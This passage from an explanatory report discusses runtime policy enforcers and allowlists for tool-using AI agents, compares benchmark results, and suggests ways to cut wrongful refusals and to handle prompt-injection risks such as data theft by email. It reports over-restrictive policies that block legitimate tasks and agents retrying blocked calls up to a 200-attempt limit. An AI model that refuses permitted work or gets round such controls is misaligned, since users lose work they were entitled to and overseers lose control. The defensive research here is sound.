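A detailed policy can also be more permissive than a simple one. One AgentDojo user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. A language model had written the allowlist and left out the email tool because of the risk of data theft, so the task failed when the list required a reply. After the agent had read the list, Sapien permitted an email only to the sender.

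### Results from different tests

These studies used different tasks, models and definitions of success, so figures can be compared within a row but not across rows.

| Study and constraint | What the figures count | Without the constraint | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiffany and colleagues, Sapien on the Toolathlon sample | Successful runs | 45 of 80 | 43 of 80 |
| Hashemi Rad and colleagues, Tool-Guard | Legitimate shop tasks completed | 92.7% | 95.6% |
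| Hashemi Rad and colleagues, Policy-Guard | Legitimate shop tasks completed | 92.7% | 85.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, enforcer during an attack | User tasks counted as complete | 9 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| *Permission Denied*, strictest policy | Coding tasks completed by GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.5% | 79.3% |
| Schneider and colleagues, stricter setting | Pairs of tools allowed in one session | All | 29.0% |
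| Leong, full enforcement by source label | Benign privileged requests from users or tools allowed | No figure given | None |

### Lowering the cost

Developers can avoid many wrong refusals by giving the agent narrow tools such as `send_money`, because policies for these tools can be precise. Each tool's documentation should also describe exactly what the tool returns. Sapien's policy writer already receives the types of the returned fields, but a type doesn't show that the database shortens a hotel's name. An invented sample record would show the usual formats without exposing the policy writer to untrusted data.

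A refusal message should include what the agent needs to change. *SecureClaw* compared agents that could continue after a refusal message with agents that couldn't. Letting agents continue raised utility by 16.0 percentage points on Agent Security Bench and by 26.7 points on a second set of tasks, without increasing the attack success rate. On the second set, it added only about a third of a tool-using turn per task.

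Models usually respond to warnings. In the *AgentLTL* experiments, they repeated the same call after a warning at most about 4% of the time, even for the type of rule they resisted most. But a warning can't help when no permitted call would complete the task. On Toolathlon, agents with an allowlist sometimes kept retrying until they hit the limit of 200 attempts. In such cases, the enforcer could tell the agent to stop and explain the problem to the user.

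If an attacker can't edit the source, the system can also wait to set permissions until the agent has the information they depend on, as with the emailed to-do list, but this adds another delay. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that the agent could begin the first stage of a task while the model writes the policy for the next, which would shorten the wait.

For irreversible actions, a person can make the final decision. A policy can't determine from the request alone how much risk the user will accept, so Tiffany and colleagues recommend placing any confirmation step after the enforcer. The user then reviews only calls that have passed the policy. In the refund example, the assistant could list and select transactions without interrupting the user, then ask them to confirm the friend's name, the account number and the £180 just before `send_money` runs. This would also let the user catch a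 mistake the policy can't detect, if the agent has chosen the wrong person from last week's senders.
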